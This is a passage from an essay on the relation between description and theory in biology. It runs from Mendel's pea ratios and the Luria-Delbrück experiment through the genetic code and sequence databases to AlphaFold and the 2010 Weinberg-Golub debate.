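Gärtner mostly crossed species that differ in many traits, some of them hard to describe, and he judged the offspring by their overall likeness to one parent or the other. In the older translation of *Experiments in Plant Hybridization*, Mendel remarks that with 100 or 200 plants from such a cross, chance decides which forms the observer sees. Thousands more such crosses would have lengthened Gärtner's record without revealing the law of heredity. Jussieu had found natural families by comparing many traits at once, but the same approach kept Gärtner from finding the law.

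### Mendel's ratios

In his first experiment, Mendel crossed peas that have round seeds with peas that have wrinkled ones. All the hybrid seeds were round. He raised 253 plants from them, let the plants fertilise themselves, and sorted the 7,324 seeds of the next generation. He counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones:

$$\frac{5474}{1850} \approx 2.96$$

An exact ratio of three to one would have meant 5,493 round seeds and 1,831 wrinkled. Mendel's counts differed from these by 19, and chance alone typically shifts a count of this size by about 37. His ratios for the other six traits fell between 2.82 and 3.16 to one.

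Then he grew 565 plants from the round seeds. Of these, 193 produced only round seeds, and 372 produced both kinds. So about a third of the round seeds bred true and about two-thirds were hybrids like their parents. The three-to-one ratio was really one to two to one, because two of the three groups look the same.

In the paper, Mendel proposes a cause only after giving these counts. Call the round form A and the wrinkled form a. Suppose that half of a hybrid's pollen cells carry A and half carry a, that the same is true of its egg cells, and that chance decides which pollen cell meets which egg cell. In modern notation, the offspring are then

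$$\left(\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 a\right)^2 = \tfrac14 AA + \tfrac12 Aa + \tfrac14 aa$$

Seeds with at least one A look round, so three-quarters of the seeds are round and a quarter are wrinkled. Mendel had never seen anything in a pollen cell that corresponded to A or a.

Mendel tested the idea with crosses that a collector would have had no reason to make. He took plants that were hybrid for both seed shape and seed colour and crossed them with plants that always have wrinkled green seeds. The wrinkled green plants contribute only the forms that are hidden in a hybrid, so each offspring shows which forms the hybrid's egg or pollen cell carried. If Mendel was right, four kinds of offspring should be equally common. When the hybrids supplied the egg cells, he got 31, 26, 27 and 26 plants of the four kinds. When they supplied the pollen, he got 24, 25, 22 and 27.

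Mendel also used the model to look for an explanation when a result didn't fit. In a cross between two species of bean, only one of the 31 plants had white flowers, although the pea law predicted about eight. Mendel suggested that the beans might have two independent factors that each produce colour, so that only one plant in 16 would lack both. He called this a mere hypothesis that rested on a very imperfect experiment.

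A theory can also bias the counting. To tell hybrids from true-breeding plants for five of his traits, Mendel grew ten seeds from each of 100 plants. About one hybrid in 18 has ten offspring that all show the prevailing trait, so he should have mistaken a few hybrids for true-breeding plants. In 1936, the statistician Ronald Fisher pointed out that Mendel should therefore have counted about 63 apparent hybrids in every 100 plants, not the 67 that his theory predicted for the true number. Mendel reported 399 in 600, almost exactly two-thirds. Chance could explain a gap of this size, but Fisher suspected that Mendel, or an assistant who knew what he expected, had adjusted some figures. Fairbanks regards the long dispute over the data as essentially resolved, and most who have re-examined them do not think Mendel committed fraud. But nobody could raise the same suspicion about the floras that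 Darwin used.

Mendel's choice of clear-cut traits drew criticism too. In 1902, the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon published photographs of peas in every shade between yellow and green, and argued that Mendel's categories did not describe real peas. Weldon and his allies had measured thousands of animals and people, and most of the traits they measured, such as height, vary smoothly, so they saw Mendel's law as a curiosity of a few garden varieties. In 1918, Fisher showed that many Mendelian factors with small effects together produce smooth variation. Weldon and his allies had more measurements, but they wrongly concluded that the law was unimportant, and nobody could have inferred the law from those measurements.

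### What Mendel had to start with

Mendel is a strong counterexample to the claim that theorists require a catalogue, but he did not start from nothing. Gärtner's book gave him a problem, a warning about what not to do, and some working knowledge, such as that a hybrid looks the same whichever species supplied the pollen. Mendel's law does not depend on any fact he took from Gärtner alone, though, because he checked what he needed on his own peas. The seed merchants' varieties mattered more, since the experiment would have failed without plants that already bred true. Gardeners had produced these by selecting plants for sale rather than by describing them.

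Mendel's training was unusual for a student of plants. Between 1851 and 1853 he studied physics, chemistry and mathematics at the University of Vienna, as well as botany and zoology. One of his physics teachers, Andreas von Ettingshausen, had written a textbook on the mathematics of combinations. The article *Johann Gregor Mendel* adds that Mendel became familiar there with the doctrine that physical and chemical processes rest on discrete units (atoms and molecules). The historian Sander Gliboff, whose argument *Mendel, Johann Gregor* summarises, thinks that Mendel's framework came from the botanist Franz Unger, who also taught him in Vienna and looked for quantitative laws in the distribution and development of plants. Mendel's search for simple laws may therefore not have come from physics.

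Mendel's question may also have come from plant and animal breeding. His abbot, Cyrill Napp, told a meeting of sheep breeders in 1837 that the real question was what animals inherit and how. *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* (van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis, 2018) reports that a local newspaper praised Mendel in 1861 for the size and taste of his peas and beans. Some historians argue that he cared less about heredity than about whether crossing can produce new species, but on any of these accounts he began with a question.

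Mendel lectured on his results in 1865 and published them in 1866, but hardly anybody used them until 1900. That year Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns, who had both found the same ratios in their own crosses, drew attention to his paper. By then, microscopists had described chromosomes, the threads that appear in a cell's nucleus when it divides. By 1903 Walter Sutton had pointed out that chromosomes come in pairs, and that the pairs separate when an animal forms eggs and sperm, just as Mendel's factors do. So description may have helped people accept the theory, as it did with common descent. But the delay has other possible causes. Mendel was shy and published in the journal of a local society, and the expert he wrote to, Carl Nägeli of Munich, was unconvinced. Mendel's next large project, on hawkweeds, also gave him confusing results, because many hawkweeds form seeds without fertilisation.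 He probably would not have found any law if he had started with hawkweeds instead of peas.

### Physicists look for new laws in biology

In August 1932, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr gave a lecture in Copenhagen called "Light and Life". Physicists had recently accepted that light behaves as a wave in some experiments and as a stream of particles in others, and that no experiment shows both completely. Bohr suggested that biologists might face a similar limit. To find out what every atom in an animal is doing, an experimenter would have to interfere with the animal so much that it would die. Biologists might therefore have to accept life as a basic fact that they cannot derive from the behaviour of atoms.

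Max Delbrück, a 25-year-old German physicist, was in the audience. He turned to biology hoping that the study of heredity, pushed far enough, would lead to a paradox that only new physical laws could resolve.

His first important work in the field was a 1935 paper on the nature of gene mutation, written with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer. It drew on experiments in which Timoféeff-Ressovsky had exposed fruit flies to X-rays and counted the mutations, or heritable changes, in their descendants. The number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, and it made no difference whether the flies received the dose quickly or slowly, so a single hit had to be enough to cause a mutation. If a mutation required two separate hits on the same gene, doubling the dose would roughly quadruple the number of mutations.

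Delbrück inferred that a gene is a molecule with several stable arrangements of its atoms, and that a mutation is a jump from one arrangement to another. A jump needs a certain amount of energy, $W$, and the random motion of heat occasionally supplies it. The average waiting time is

$$t = \tau\, e^{W/kT}$$

where $\tau$ is the time of a single atomic vibration, about a hundred-trillionth of a second, and $kT$ measures the energy of heat at temperature $T$. The result is extremely sensitive to $W$. If $W$ is 30 times $kT$, the molecule lasts about a tenth of a second. At 50 times $kT$ it lasts more than a year, and at 60 times, some 30,000 years. An ordinary chemical bond can therefore explain how a gene passes unchanged through many generations and still mutates now and then.

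These researchers proposed a theory of the gene with no idea of its chemistry, but they relied on earlier descriptive work. Recognising a mutant fly requires knowing what normal flies look like, and Timoféeff-Ressovsky used stocks and breeding methods that Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York had developed over years of collecting fly mutants. The researchers also underestimated the size of a gene, calculating about a thousand atoms from the X-ray results when a typical gene has tens of thousands or more.

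Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, made Delbrück's model famous in his short 1944 book *What Is Life?* He argued that a gene must be a solid whose atoms follow no repeating pattern, so that their order can encode instructions, which he called a code-script. To show that a few symbols are enough for such a code, he pointed out that Morse code makes $2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30$ different signs from dots and dashes in groups of up to four. He also shared Delbrück's expectation that living matter might reveal new laws of physics. James Watson, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins, who shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, all said the book had influenced them.

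Delbrück meanwhile had moved to California, where he wanted to work on something as simple for biologists as the hydrogen atom is for physicists. In 1937 he met Emory Ellis, who was growing bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. One virus can produce a hundred or more within half an hour. On a plate covered with bacteria, each virus and its descendants kill a small patch, leaving a clear spot that the experimenter can count. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven of these viruses and a single strain of bacteria so that their results would be comparable. Like Mendel with his peas, he limited the variety he studied, whereas a naturalist would have wanted more kinds. People who hope for a physics-style theory of neural networks start from similarly simplified cases.

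### A test that used the noise

When a virus attacks a bacterial culture, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the bacteria die. It often turns cloudy again because a few bacteria have survived, and the virus cannot infect their descendants. Many biologists thought that contact with the virus had made the survivors resistant. According to Genes to Genomes, others saw no reason why bacteria should follow different rules of heredity from plants and animals, and thought that the resistant bacteria had arisen by chance before the virus was added.

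Delbrück and Salvador Luria, an Italian biologist who had also fled Europe, found a way to decide between these views. A footnote in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) reads "Theory by M. D., experiments by S. E. L." They first explain that the obvious experiment, exposing the offspring of a surviving bacterium to the virus, cannot settle the question because the offspring would survive whichever view is right.

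The difference lies in how much separate cultures vary. Suppose a culture starts from one bacterium and doubles ten times, to 1,024. A mutation in one cell during the last doubling leaves one resistant bacterium. A mutation at the first division leaves 512, because the mutant doubles nine more times. So a few cultures should contain many resistant bacteria, and most should contain few or none. If the virus causes the resistance, no bacteria are resistant before it arrives. Every bacterium then has the same small chance of surviving, and all the cultures should end up with similar numbers of survivors.

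The variance measures the spread of a set of counts as the average squared distance from the mean. For rare, independent events, it roughly equals the mean. Luria therefore counted resistant bacteria both in separate cultures and in repeated samples from one culture, where the counts vary only through chance in sampling.

| What Luria counted | Number of counts | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
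| Samples from one culture | 10 | 51.4 | 27 |
| Samples from separate cultures | 10 | 62 | 3,498 |
| Whole separate cultures | 87 | 28.6 | 6,431 |

The ten separate cultures in the table gave counts from 10 to 183. Among the 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria and four had more than 200. If each bacterium had the same small, independent chance of surviving, fewer than one culture in a trillion should have had no survivors.

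The 29 empty cultures also gave the mutation rate. If cultures have $m$ mutations each on average, and mutations are rare and independent, the share of cultures with none is

$$p_0 = e^{-m}$$

Here $p_0 = 29/87 = 0.33$, so $m = 1.10$. Each culture had grown to $2.4 \times 10^8$ bacteria from a tiny number, and nearly every bacterium in it had come from a division. Luria and Delbrück measured time in units slightly longer than a division cycle, which brings in the factor $\ln 2$:

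$$\frac{1.10}{2.4 \times 10^8} \times \ln 2 \approx 0.32 \times 10^{-8}$$

That is about three mutations for every billion bacteria per division cycle. Luria and Delbrück could not see the mutations happen, but they measured the rate by counting the cultures in which none had occurred.

A second method of estimating the mutation rate, which uses the average number of resistant bacteria instead of the number of empty cultures, gave a rate about five times as high. In nearly every experiment, the cultures also varied more than the theory predicted. Luria and Delbrück attributed these discrepancies to an excess of early mutations, which produce very large families, and suggested that bacteria might mutate more readily while growing fast. The discrepancies affect the estimate of the exact rate, but they do not support the rival view, which predicts far less variation than Luria found.

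The experiment fits awkwardly into an argument about description and theory. Luria began by trying to measure the proportion of resistant bacteria accurately, but his results varied from day to day. Someone compiling a table of such proportions would have blamed poor technique. Luria and Delbrück eventually realised that the mutation hypothesis requires large fluctuations, so the scatter was the evidence they needed. They also thought that apparent irreproducibility had held back the quantitative study of bacterial variation in general. They needed theory to recognise the scatter as a result, but Luria had observed it before they understood what it meant.

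Luria and Delbrück claimed only that their bacteria became resistant independently of the virus, and added that it remained to be seen whether this was the general rule. In 2007, Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues showed that a bacterium used to make yoghurt can insert pieces of an attacking virus into its own DNA and pass the resulting immunity on to its descendants. This is the kind of inherited resistance, caused by the virus itself, that Luria and Delbrück had ruled out for their strain.

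### The double helix

Physicists are less clearly responsible for the discovery of what genes are made of. In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, medical researchers in New York, reported that purified DNA can permanently turn one type of pneumonia bacterium into another, a result they reached through years of patient chemistry. Delbrück knew of the work, but he and his colleagues did little with it until 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a bacteriophage infects a bacterium, mainly its DNA enters the cell.

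Watson, who had been Luria's student, and Crick, a former physicist, worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge in 1953 without doing any experiments on DNA themselves. They built models from metal rods and plates and checked them against at least three sets of other people's measurements.

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had measured the amounts of the four bases, the units that vary along the DNA molecule, in the DNA of different species. The proportions differ between species, but the amount of adenine is always close to that of thymine, and the amount of guanine close to that of cytosine. In human DNA, adenine and thymine each make up about 30 per cent of the bases, and guanine and cytosine about 20 per cent each. Chargaff published the regularity in 1950 and wrote that he could not yet say whether it was more than an accident.

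Rosalind Franklin and Wilkins, at King's College London, had X-ray pictures of DNA fibres. Franklin's best picture showed the cross-shaped pattern that a helix produces. The positions of the spots showed that the structure repeats every 34 ångströms along the molecule and that neighbouring bases are 3.4 ångströms apart, so one full turn contains ten bases. Wilkins showed Watson the picture without Franklin's knowledge, and Crick read her measurements in a report to the laboratory's funder. From the symmetry she recorded, he inferred that the molecule has two chains running in opposite directions.

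Finally, the chemist Jerry Donohue told them that the textbooks showed some of the bases with hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. With the corrected shapes, Watson found that an adenine joined to a thymine is as wide as a guanine joined to a cytosine. Either pair fits between the two chains, which explains Chargaff's ratios. The sequence of bases on one chain also determines the sequence on the other, which suggests how a cell could copy a gene.

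Guesses made with fewer measurements had failed. In late 1951, Watson and Crick built a model with three chains and the bases on the outside. It was wrong partly because Watson had misremembered how much water Franklin had found in the fibres, and she saw immediately that it was wrong. Linus Pauling, the leading structural chemist of the time, published another incorrect three-chain model in early 1953, using older X-ray pictures.

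The double helix required only a little description. Chargaff's figures for a number of species were the closest thing to a catalogue, and the rest of the description came from a few precise pictures of one substance. Franklin's notebooks suggest that she was close to the answer in February 1953, and a patient experimenter might have reached it a little later without building models.

### Guessing the genetic code

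The double helix raised a problem that looked ideal for theorists. Proteins are chains built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid, and the order of the four bases in a gene must specify the order of the amino acids. Single bases can specify only 4 amino acids and pairs only 16, but there are 64 possible triplets. Theorists had to work out which triplet stands for which amino acid, and why there are exactly 20.

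George Gamow, a physicist who had helped to develop the Big Bang theory, proposed an answer in 1954. He saw diamond-shaped hollows between the bases of the double helix and suggested that each kind of hollow holds one kind of amino acid. Two of a hollow's four corners belong to a base pair, which is one of two types. The other two corners can hold any two bases, which gives ten combinations if their order doesn't matter, so there are $2 \times 10 = 20$ kinds of hollow.

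In Gamow's scheme, neighbouring hollows share bases, so the triplets overlap. The message GATC contains GAT and then, one base later, ATC. This restricts which amino acids can be neighbours. The triplet after GAT must begin with AT, so there are only four possibilities. If chemists find an amino acid that is followed by 17 different others in real proteins, that amino acid must have at least five triplets, because four triplets allow at most 16 successors.

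By 1957 chemists had worked out many fragments of protein sequence. Sydney Brenner went through the known neighbours of each amino acid and found that an overlapping code would need more than the 64 possible triplets. This refuted Gamow's code and every other fully overlapping triplet code. Brenner's argument was clever, but it depended on a list of sequences that other people had compiled for other reasons.

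If triplets don't overlap, the cell needs a way to find where each one begins. In 1957, Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel suggested that only some triplets stand for amino acids, and that reading from the wrong place gives only triplets that don't. In the message CAGCAG, for example, starting at the second base gives AGC, and starting at the third gives GCA. If CAG stands for an amino acid, AGC and GCA must not.

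Four triplets, AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU (U replaces T in RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's message), are useless in such a code. In a run of A's, for example, a reader finds AAA wherever it starts. The other triplets fall into sets of three, like CAG, AGC and GCA, and each set can supply only one meaningful member:

$$64 - 4 = 60, \qquad 60 / 3 = 20$$

Twenty is an upper limit, but Crick and his colleagues also wrote out a set of 20 triplets that works. Their code answered both questions and gave exactly the right number without any adjustment. They warned that their assumptions were too shaky for them to have much confidence in it, but many people found the result compelling.

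The proposed code was wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, two biochemists at the National Institutes of Health, added RNA made only of U's to an extract of broken bacteria that could still make protein. The extract made a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine, so UUU had a meaning even though the proposed code had ruled it out. By 1966 biochemists had completed the table. Of the 64 triplets, 61 stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a chain. Some amino acids have six triplets and others only one, and the cell finds the right starting point from a signal at the beginning of the message.

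The theorists also had successes. In 1955, Crick predicted that small adaptor molecules must carry each amino acid to its place on the message, because he could see no way for an amino acid to recognise bases directly. Biochemists who did not know of the prediction soon found such molecules. At the end of 1961, Crick, Brenner and two colleagues showed that cells read the message in threes from a fixed starting point, using only the visible effects of mutations in a bacteriophage. The same reasoning applies to any text read in groups of three. Adding a letter early in THE OLD MAN SAW HER gives THE XOL DMA NSA WHE R, which garbles everything after the added letter. Adding three letters close together gives THE XOL XDX MAN SAW HER, which preserves most of the message. In the virus, one or two added bases usually destroyed the gene's function, but three often restored it.

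Theorists achieved these successes by working out what any mechanism of this type must do and then looking for the consequences, but they failed when they tried to derive the particular mechanism that cells use. In 1968, Crick suggested that the assignment of triplets to amino acids may be largely an accident of early evolution, preserved because almost any change would have been fatal once many proteins depended on it. If so, theorists could not have derived the assignment from first principles.

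### How much did the physicists matter?

Gunther Stent, a member of Delbrück's circle, gave the classic account in a 1968 essay. He wrote that the search for a paradox and for new laws of physics drew able people into biology and led them to ask how a gene stores and copies information, a question biochemists had largely ignored. The historian Donald Fleming argued around the same time that physicists who had emigrated from Europe, above all Delbrück, Schrödinger and Leo Szilard, were central to the change.

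Max Perutz, who worked out the structure of haemoglobin, was much less impressed. In a 1987 review, he concluded that the correct ideas in Schrödinger's book were mostly not new, and that most of the new ones were already known to be wrong when it was written. Perutz belonged to the tradition that used X-rays to find the structures of large molecules, which has a smaller part in Stent's story. Perutz and Stent were each partly defending their own tradition.

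Two later historians questioned the influence of ideas from physics on other grounds. Lily Kay stressed the money and policies of the Rockefeller Foundation, which supported a molecular approach to life well before Schrödinger's book. In her history of the genetic code, she pointed out that the biochemists Nirenberg and Matthaei broke the code, not the theorists who treated it as a cipher. Evelyn Fox Keller argued in 1990 that the physicists brought biology fewer usable theories than Stent suggested, and that they mainly lent it the language, confidence and social authority of physics.

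The evidence supports the critics on the physicists' theories. Nobody found the new physical laws that Delbrück had hoped for, and the structure of DNA depended on ordinary chemistry. He left bacteriophages in the 1950s to study how a fungus responds to light, still looking for a paradox. Stent's argument is stronger when applied to the physicists' methods. Delbrück's insistence on a simple system and on counting led fairly directly to the 1943 test. No biologist had devised such a test, although a statistician could have supplied the mathematics.

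Whichever side is right about the physicists, Mendel refutes the premise that only description could have led to a theory. He found a general law by testing a question on 22 varieties of pea, when the largest descriptive record in the field had yielded none. The genetic code is the best case for the view that description had to come first. Theorists, including some of the cleverest people in science, worked on it for eight years with a finite set of possibilities, but they got the table wrong, and it took experiments to find the right one.

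## Collecting after theory: sequence and structure databases

By 1966, biologists had solved the genetic code and had a general theory of how genes work, but they went on to collect more than ever. We would not expect this if cataloguing were only an early stage of a science. Strasser (2012) argues in *Collecting Nature* that too much recent research consists of collecting and comparing for the usual history of biology to be right. In that history, experimenters displaced naturalists from the late nineteenth century onwards, and molecular biology completed the change.

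### Dayhoff's *Atlas*

In the 1950s biochemists learned to determine the order of amino acids in a protein and began to compare the same protein in different animals. Strasser (2010), in *Collecting, Comparing, and Computing Sequences*, describes how Margareta and Birger Blombäck in Stockholm compared a fragment of a blood-clotting protein in 22 species of mammal. Some positions in the fragment had not changed during the evolution of mammals. The Blombäcks inferred that these positions matter for clotting, since natural selection tends to remove harmful changes. Without Darwin's theory they would have had no reason to think that the blood of other mammals could show which parts of a human protein matter for clotting.

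People who tried to guess the genetic code collected more widely, because a sequence from any protein could help them test a proposed code. In 1962 Richard Eck of the US National Cancer Institute published 61 protein sequences, then the largest collection, and a complete proposed solution to the code. His solution relied on overlapping triplets and was wrong, but the error did not affect the sequences.

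Three years later Eck, Margaret Dayhoff and two colleagues published the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*. Dayhoff had a doctorate in quantum chemistry and had used punched-card machines to calculate the energies of molecules. The first edition had just under 100 pages and gave the sequences of about 70 proteins. According to Strasser, it was the first such collection not made to answer one particular question. The compilers stored the sequences on punched cards, so a computer could print the book and analyse the sequences.

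Many biochemists were glad to have the *Atlas* but did not regard it as research. One of them, John Edsall, told Dayhoff that compiling it hardly counted as the original work that the American Society of Biological Chemists expected of its members. The work took more judgement than he acknowledged. Dayhoff complained that nearly every published sequence contained a misprint, and there was no reference work to check them against, so she and her colleagues had to go back to the experimental evidence for each sequence.

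Dayhoff and Eck also got results from the collection that nobody could have got from a single protein. If one position in a protein changes from alanine to glycine and later from glycine to serine, a comparison of the first version with the last shows one difference, although there were two changes. To correct for this, they counted how often each amino acid had replaced each of the others in all the proteins in the collection. They estimated that two versions of cytochrome c, a protein that cells use to get energy from food, had undergone as many as 92 changes, although they differed in only 52 places. In 1966 they used such estimates to draw a family tree of species from yeast to humans.

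This use of sequences depended on a theory that was only a few years old. Until about 1960 biochemists were not sure that DNA alone determines the sequence of a protein. Once they accepted this, they could treat differences between proteins as a record of past mutations. In 1965 Emil Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling called such molecules documents of evolutionary history.

The *Atlas* resembled a museum in how it collected material as well as in how people used it. Dayhoff asked biochemists for unpublished sequences in return for a copy of the book, much as Linnaeus had received specimens and corrections from his correspondents. But experimenters want credit for finding a sequence first, and the *Atlas* did not settle who had. Its compilers also held the copyright, which annoyed people who thought anyone should be free to share published results. In *The Experimenter's Museum*, Strasser (2011)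 finds the same disputes over credit and ownership behind GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences founded in 1982. GenBank's managers later got around the credit problem with the help of journals, which began to require authors to submit their sequences.

### A third group of organisms

Carl Woese, a biologist at the University of Illinois, had worked on the genetic code in the 1960s and wanted to know how the machinery that reads it had evolved. To find out, he needed a family tree that included bacteria, which have few visible traits to compare. In *Phylogenetic structure of the prokaryotic domain*, Woese and Fox (1977) started from Zuckerkandl and Pauling's idea that an organism's genes are the best record of its ancestry. They compared one molecule, the RNA in the smaller part of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins. Every organism that reproduces itself has this RNA,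 it is easy to isolate, and its sequence changes slowly enough that very distant relatives are still recognisable.

Nobody could yet read the whole molecule, which is about 1,500 letters long in bacteria. Woese's group cut it with an enzyme that breaks RNA after every G, spread the fragments out on a sheet, and worked out each fragment's sequence. The list of fragments from one organism was its catalogue. Woese did much of the reading himself for more than a decade. *The discovery of archaea* quotes his recollection of telling himself, "Woese, you have destroyed your mind again today," as he walked home.

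To compare organisms A and B, the group ignored fragments shorter than six letters, which often match by chance, and calculated

$$S_{AB} = \frac{2N_{AB}}{N_A + N_B}$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of letters in the remaining fragments of catalogues A and B, and $N_{AB}$ is the number in fragments that appear in both. For example, if A has 400 letters, B has 360 and they share 95, the score is 190/760, or 0.25. Identical catalogues score 1.

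Woese and Fox published the scores for 13 catalogues. Three came from the main cell body of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus: yeast, duckweed and mouse cells. Six came from ordinary bacteria or, in one case, from the duckweed's chloroplasts, the parts of a plant cell that capture light. Four came from microbes that produce methane, which everyone classed as bacteria. These are the average scores within and between the groups:

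| | Eukaryotes | Ordinary bacteria | Methane producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotes | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary bacteria | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Methane producers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The methane producers were no closer to other bacteria than to yeast. Pairs from different groups scored at most 0.14, while pairs within a group scored at least 0.19. Woese and Fox concluded that there are three primary lines of descent and named the new one the archaebacteria, now called archaea. The little that chemists knew about the methane producers fitted this conclusion. For example, their cell walls lack a substance typical of bacterial walls.

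The duckweed's chloroplast RNA scored 0.31 against a blue-green bacterium but only 0.11 against RNA from elsewhere in the same plant's cells. This supports the theory that chloroplasts descend from bacteria that once lived inside other cells.

Woese and Fox used the theory to choose which molecule to catalogue, but it did not predict a third group. They argued that the accepted division of life into cells with a nucleus and cells without one had obscured how cells are related, because it sorts them by how they are organised, which reveals little about their ancestry. In Linnaeus's terms, they thought biologists had mistaken an artificial group for a natural one.

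They were careful about the order of branching because the scores reflect the number of mutations, not the passage of time, so one of the three lines might have split off much earlier than the others. Many biologists now think that the main eukaryotic line arose from within the archaea, which would leave two primary lines. They reached this view by comparing more molecules from more organisms, including archaea unknown in 1977.

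The collection of ribosomal RNA sequences grew to about 400 by 1985, and the standard manual for classifying bacteria later adopted a framework based on it. Microbiologists also found a use for the collection unrelated to the deep branches of the tree. *The small things can matter* explains that they can identify a microbe nobody has managed to grow in a laboratory by the position of its RNA among the known sequences. Nair (2012) traces the study of the human microbiome, the microbes that live on and in people, back to the 1977 paper.

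### Computing the shape of a protein

A protein folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen used chemicals to unfold a protein called ribonuclease. When he removed the chemicals, the protein recovered its shape and function by itself. He concluded that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. In principle, then, anyone who knows the sequence and the forces between atoms should be able to calculate the shape.

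The calculation proved extremely hard. A simulation has to move all the atoms in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so following a protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold requires roughly a trillion steps. In 2011 a group at D. E. Shaw Research in New York used a specially built computer to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins of at most 80 amino acids, and the results matched the known shapes. So simulating the physics works, at least for small proteins that fold fast. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, say that this approach has proved very difficult even for moderately large proteins, because the computation takes too long, the available models of the forces are not accurate enough, and a protein's stability depends on its surroundings.

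Meanwhile, experimenters had been measuring protein shapes one at a time with X-rays and other methods, and each took months or years of work. In 1971 they founded the Protein Data Bank to store the results, starting with seven structures. By 2021 it held just over 180,000, as *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* reports, while a companion archive held almost 220 million protein sequences.

The second route to prediction uses these collections in place of a simulation. Suppose that two amino acids, far apart along the chain, touch in the folded protein because they have opposite charges. A mutation that reverses one charge makes the protein less stable, and a later mutation that reverses the other restores the stability. Among thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A researcher who lines up the sequences, as Dayhoff did, can use this pattern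 to guess which positions touch.

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind, predicts the position of every atom in a protein except the hydrogens, using the protein's sequence and the sequences of its relatives. Jumper and colleagues trained it on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by 30 April 2018. They searched for relatives in several databases, one of which covers more than two billion sequences. Many of those sequences came from surveys of genes in soil and seawater, by people who were mostly trying to find out what lives there. When Jumper and colleagues left out the two databases that draw most on such surveys, average accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale.

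The test came in 2020 at CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, measured along the protein's backbone after leaving out the worst-fitting 5 per cent. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The network also did well on thousands of structures released after its training cutoff, including proteins unlike any in its training data.

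### Is a good prediction a theory?

AlphaFold 2 predicts new facts very well, which is half of what a theory needs, but it is less clear whether it explains any. *Defining the Scientific method* (Nature Methods, 2009) had already asked whether lists of parts and correlations are science if nobody has a model of how the parts work. It answered with a qualified no, based on the usual definition of the scientific method, and acknowledged that others would disagree. It quoted the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that hypotheses are the whole point of science because theory is understanding.

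AlphaFold 2 looks like a case of prediction without understanding. It predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which the protein folds. Jumper and colleagues say that it produces the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which is not always the one physics would give. For example, some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin, and AlphaFold 2 can predict their folded shape without being given any information about the haem. That is useful to a biologist, but a physical theory would predict that the chain does not fold without the haem.

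However, the network also works on new shapes, so it has learned something more general than a list. Its designers built in some geometry, such as the rule that the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus that from B to C, but no rule for hydrogen bonds, which it forms correctly anyway. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it candidate shapes for proteins without the sequences of any relatives, and its confidence scores were good at picking out the accurate ones. This suggests that the network contains a rough version of the physics. If it does, nobody has written that version down in a form that a person could use to explain why a protein has its shape.

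Later systems have widened the range of predictions but done less to settle this question. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, and has less geometry built in than its predecessor. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill replaced the amino acids that hold a small molecule in place, then tested AlphaFold 3 and similar systems on the altered proteins. The systems often put the molecule in the same spot, even though nothing physical held it there anymore. They seem to have relied partly on memorized patterns of where such molecules usually go.

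Biologists now have predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, according to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*. This suggests that AlphaFold is better described as an instrument than as a theory of folding. Biologists can use it to predict a protein's shape, but they still have to explain that shape, much as Malpighi could see the capillaries through his microscope but not what they were for.

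### Weinberg against Golub

In April 2010, ten years after the first draft of the human genome, *Nature* printed two opposing essays on cancer research. Robert Weinberg, one of the leading cancer biologists of the time, argued that hypotheses should come first. He accepted that the human genome sequence had helped tens of thousands of research programmes, but he objected to what followed, especially the sequencing of whole tumours, which he thought had produced a few new cancer genes at very high cost. He asked whether one large project was worth the loss of 20 or 30 small ones that test hypotheses, and he feared that young scientists would leave the field if they could not get money for such work. He also thought that the huge wiring diagrams of signals inside cells, known as hairballs, had given little insight into why cells behave as they do.

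Todd Golub, a cancer geneticist, argued for collecting data first. The blog post *hypotheses or data first* summarises his essay as arguing that surveys of genomes had led to breakthroughs that hypothesis-driven research could not have produced. The gene IDH1, which Weinberg lists among the modest gains, supports Golub's argument. In 2008 researchers sequenced more than 20,000 genes in 22 brain tumours and found that IDH1 was often mutated. It codes for an enzyme in ordinary metabolism, and hardly anyone would have proposed it as a cancer gene. Drugs that block the mutant enzyme have since reached patients, the first in 2018 for a leukaemia and another in 2024 for certain brain tumours.

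This counts against Weinberg's judgement of the gains, but his argument about cost is harder to answer, because nobody knows what the small projects that lost their funding would have found. In the same issue, Nature's *The human genome at ten* reported that the leaders of both genome projects, Francis Collins and Craig Venter, thought the sequence had so far done little for human health. It also noted that gathering data was getting easier, but establishing what each stretch of DNA does remained hard.

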